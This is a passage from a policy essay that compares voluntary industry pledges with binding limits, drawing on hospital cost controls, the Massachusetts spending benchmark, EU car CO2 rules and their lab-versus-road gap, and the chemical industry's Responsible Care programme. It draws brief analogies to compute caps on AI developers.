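State programmes offer a better comparison, because different states ran different kinds of programme in the same years. Sloan estimated that mandatory programmes with penalties had no clear effect in their first two years, but had lowered the cost of an admission by about 10% by the sixth. Programmes that hospitals joined voluntarily and state programmes that could only give advice had no significant effect on average in the 1970s.

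The Carter administration also asked hospitals directly to limit their spending growth. In December 1978 it requested a limit of 9.7% for 1979, and in August 1980 it set a guideline of 13.4% for 1980. Hospitals exceeded both. Inflation explains most of the first miss, because the request assumed that the prices hospitals paid would rise by 7.9%, and they rose by about 11%. The second request came after the House had rejected controls and more than half the year had passed.

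The threat of a limit can also make companies spend more. A hospital that expects next year's cap to depend on this year's spending can raise its cap by spending more now. The 1979 bill therefore reduced the cap for hospitals that had exceeded their guideline in the year before controls began. An AI developer that expected a cap of twice this year's compute would have the same reason to rent extra chips before the end of the year. A government can avoid this by basing the cap on a year that is already over, as Carter's first bill did.

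### The Massachusetts benchmark

Massachusetts had one of the mandatory programmes in Sloan's study and later abandoned it. Since 2012 the state has instead set a yearly benchmark for the growth of health spending per resident. The benchmark was 3.6% for 2013 to 2017, 3.1% for 2018 to 2022, and 3.6% again from 2023. It covers doctors, medicines and insurance costs as well as hospitals.

The benchmark is a threshold for review rather than a cap. One state agency collects and publishes the figures. Another, the Health Policy Commission, examines insurers and providers whose spending has grown too fast, and can require them to write and carry out a performance improvement plan.

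The commission waited almost ten years to use this power. In January 2022 it ordered Mass General Brigham, the state's largest hospital system, to submit a plan. It had calculated that the system's spending on commercially insured patients exceeded the benchmark by a total of $293 million between 2014 and 2019. The commission rejected the system's first proposal as inadequate and that September approved one that promised savings of about $128 million a year. It later concluded that Mass General Brigham had completed the plan successfully.

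The maximum penalty for refusing to file a plan, or failing to carry it out in good faith, was $500,000. Mass General Brigham took in roughly $16 billion a year, or $500,000 about every 16 minutes. Its managers probably cared far more about public criticism and their next request to the state. They were already seeking approval for a large expansion into the Boston suburbs, and withdrew part of the proposal a few months after the commission's order.

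Statewide health spending grew by about 3.5% a year on average until 2019, close to the benchmark. After the pandemic it grew much faster, by 5.8% in 2022 and 8.6% in 2023. The early record is encouraging, but health spending also grew slowly elsewhere in the country for much of that time. When costs rose sharply everywhere, publication and a small penalty did not keep Massachusetts near its benchmark.

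Everyone could at least see the failure in the state's figures, but researchers studying the Voluntary Effort had only national totals and a survey by the hospitals' own association.

### The car makers' promise of 140 grams

In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. New cars had averaged about 186 grams in 1995. Japanese and Korean makers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. The Commission accepted these commitments instead of a law, but said it would consider legislation if the makers failed.

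The promise had several advantages over the telephone agreement. It was written and public, it set a numerical target and a deadline, and progress was measured with a test that every new model already had to pass. The Commission and the associations published progress reports. But the commitment covered the association's average, and no company had its own target. A maker of heavy cars could leave the reductions to competitors that sold small ones without breaking the commitment.

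New cars sold in the European Union averaged about 154 grams in 2008, so emissions had fallen by 32 of the promised 46 grams, or about 70%. Some of the drop came from buyers switching to diesel, which they might have done anyway because many countries taxed it lightly.

The Commission had decided by early 2007 that the makers would miss the target, and the European Union adopted a binding regulation in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each company received its own target, which depended on the average weight of its cars:

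target in grams per kilometre = 130 + 0.0457 × (average weight in kilograms − 1,372).

For example, a company whose cars averaged 1,572 kilograms had a target of about 139 grams. If it exceeded its target, it paid for every car it sold: €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by four grams would owe €140 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same company would owe €380 million.

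The average fell to 127 grams in 2013, two years before the 130-gram target applied in full, and to just under 120 in 2015. It had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and it fell by almost five grams a year over the next seven years. The regulation was not the only cause. Emissions fell by 13 grams between 2007 and 2009, when fuel was expensive, a recession pushed buyers towards cheaper cars, and several governments paid people to scrap old ones. But car makers also knew by then that a law was coming, which may have contributed to the fall.

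A later change gives clearer evidence that the fines mattered. Average emissions rose slightly between 2016 and 2019, when car makers already met the old target. A much stricter target of 95 grams took effect in 2020, and that year emissions fell by about 12% and electric cars' share of sales roughly tripled. Subsidies and the pandemic probably contributed, but makers had also timed new electric models for the deadline.

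Car makers have kept lobbying, sometimes successfully. In 2025 the European Union let them meet that year's stricter target as an average over three years instead of in 2025 alone. Lawmakers can therefore loosen a binding limit too, though the car makers had to persuade governments and the European Parliament in public.

### Meeting the limit in the laboratory

The regulation applied to emissions measured in a laboratory test, and cars can emit more than that on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel records from about a million cars. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), it found that in 2001 cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the test, and that by 2015 they used about 42% more.

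Official average emissions fell by 30% in that period, from about 170 grams to just under 120. Adding the gap gives on-road emissions of about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a drop of only 8%. The on-road figures are approximate because the drivers in the sample may not be typical, but most of the official improvement seems not to have occurred in actual driving.

Makers could achieve much of this legally. The test procedure was old and left them many choices, such as how to prepare the tyres and how fully to charge the battery. They could also favour technologies that did especially well in the test, such as engines that switch off when the car stops, which save more fuel in a test with long pauses than on a motorway.

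The gap had begun to widen under the voluntary commitment, before there were fines. The fines made each gram cut in laboratory tests worth more money, and the gap grew quickly after 2009. A FLOP limit that did not count synthetic data generation could open a similar gap between an AI developer's reported and real compute.

The European Union introduced a more realistic test in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to record their fuel use. The European Commission's first results, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, emitted about three and a half times their official figure, mainly because people charged them less often than the test assumed. The Commission could find this error because it collected data from cars in use.

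### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's main American association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. But in the programme's first decade, the association neither required outside checks on whether members followed the codes nor expelled members for breaking them.

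King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, both members and non-members. American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with what they would expect for its size and industry, so that they could compare a large pesticide plant with a small paint factory.

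Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that some companies joined for the programme's reputation without doing the work, and that industries have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit penalties.

Using later data and a different method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) similarly estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. But in a separate study they found that members' plants had fewer accidents. A serious accident is visible, and it can ruin the company and damage the whole industry's reputation, so members had good reasons to prevent one even without a penalty from the association. Slightly higher emissions do a company much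 less harm. AI developers may likewise keep promises about preventing a public disaster more reliably than promises about how many chips they use.

### Why promises and laws are hard to compare

Industries tend to make promises when a law already looks likely, and the threat of that law can change their behaviour whether or not they promise anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) found that toxic emissions in the United States fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and they attribute this to companies trying to head off stricter laws. Crediting a pledge with all of such an improvement overstates the pledge's effect.

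Timing creates another bias. Hospitals made their promise soon after spending growth reached its highest level in a decade. Growth that high often falls without any policy, so almost any campaign begun in 1977 would have looked successful at first.

A binding law can look less effective than it is because legislators often act where a promise has failed, which may leave the law with the hardest cases. It can also look more effective than it is if legislators wait until the technology is cheap enough for companies to comply. Sloan notes that the states with strict hospital programmes had high costs, political support for regulation and experienced officials. He doubts that the same rules would have worked as well in Montana, Tennessee or Kansas.

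Selection could also explain part of the Responsible Care result. If the companies that joined had older plants that were harder to clean up, they might have improved slowly under any programme. King and Lenox's comparison allowed for size and type of business, but not for every difference between members and non-members. Their study still makes it unlikely that the programme greatly reduced pollution, because members would then have to have been on course to do much worse than similar non-members.

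Some conclusions hold despite these problems. A promise made under threat can produce real restraint for a year or two, as it probably did in American hospitals. The evidence that the restraint lasts without the threat is weak, and voluntary state programmes did worse on average than mandatory ones covering the same industry in the same years. Selection also can't easily explain the car makers' sharp improvement in 2020, because the same companies had faced the same regulator for years and changed course when the stricter target arrived.

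None of the cases tests the design that Carter proposed in 1979, a voluntary target with a binding limit already in law for anyone who missed it. Under that design, the threat would remain after the vote, and companies that met their targets would avoid most of the regulation. Each company would need its own target, though, so that it could not rely on the restraint of others.
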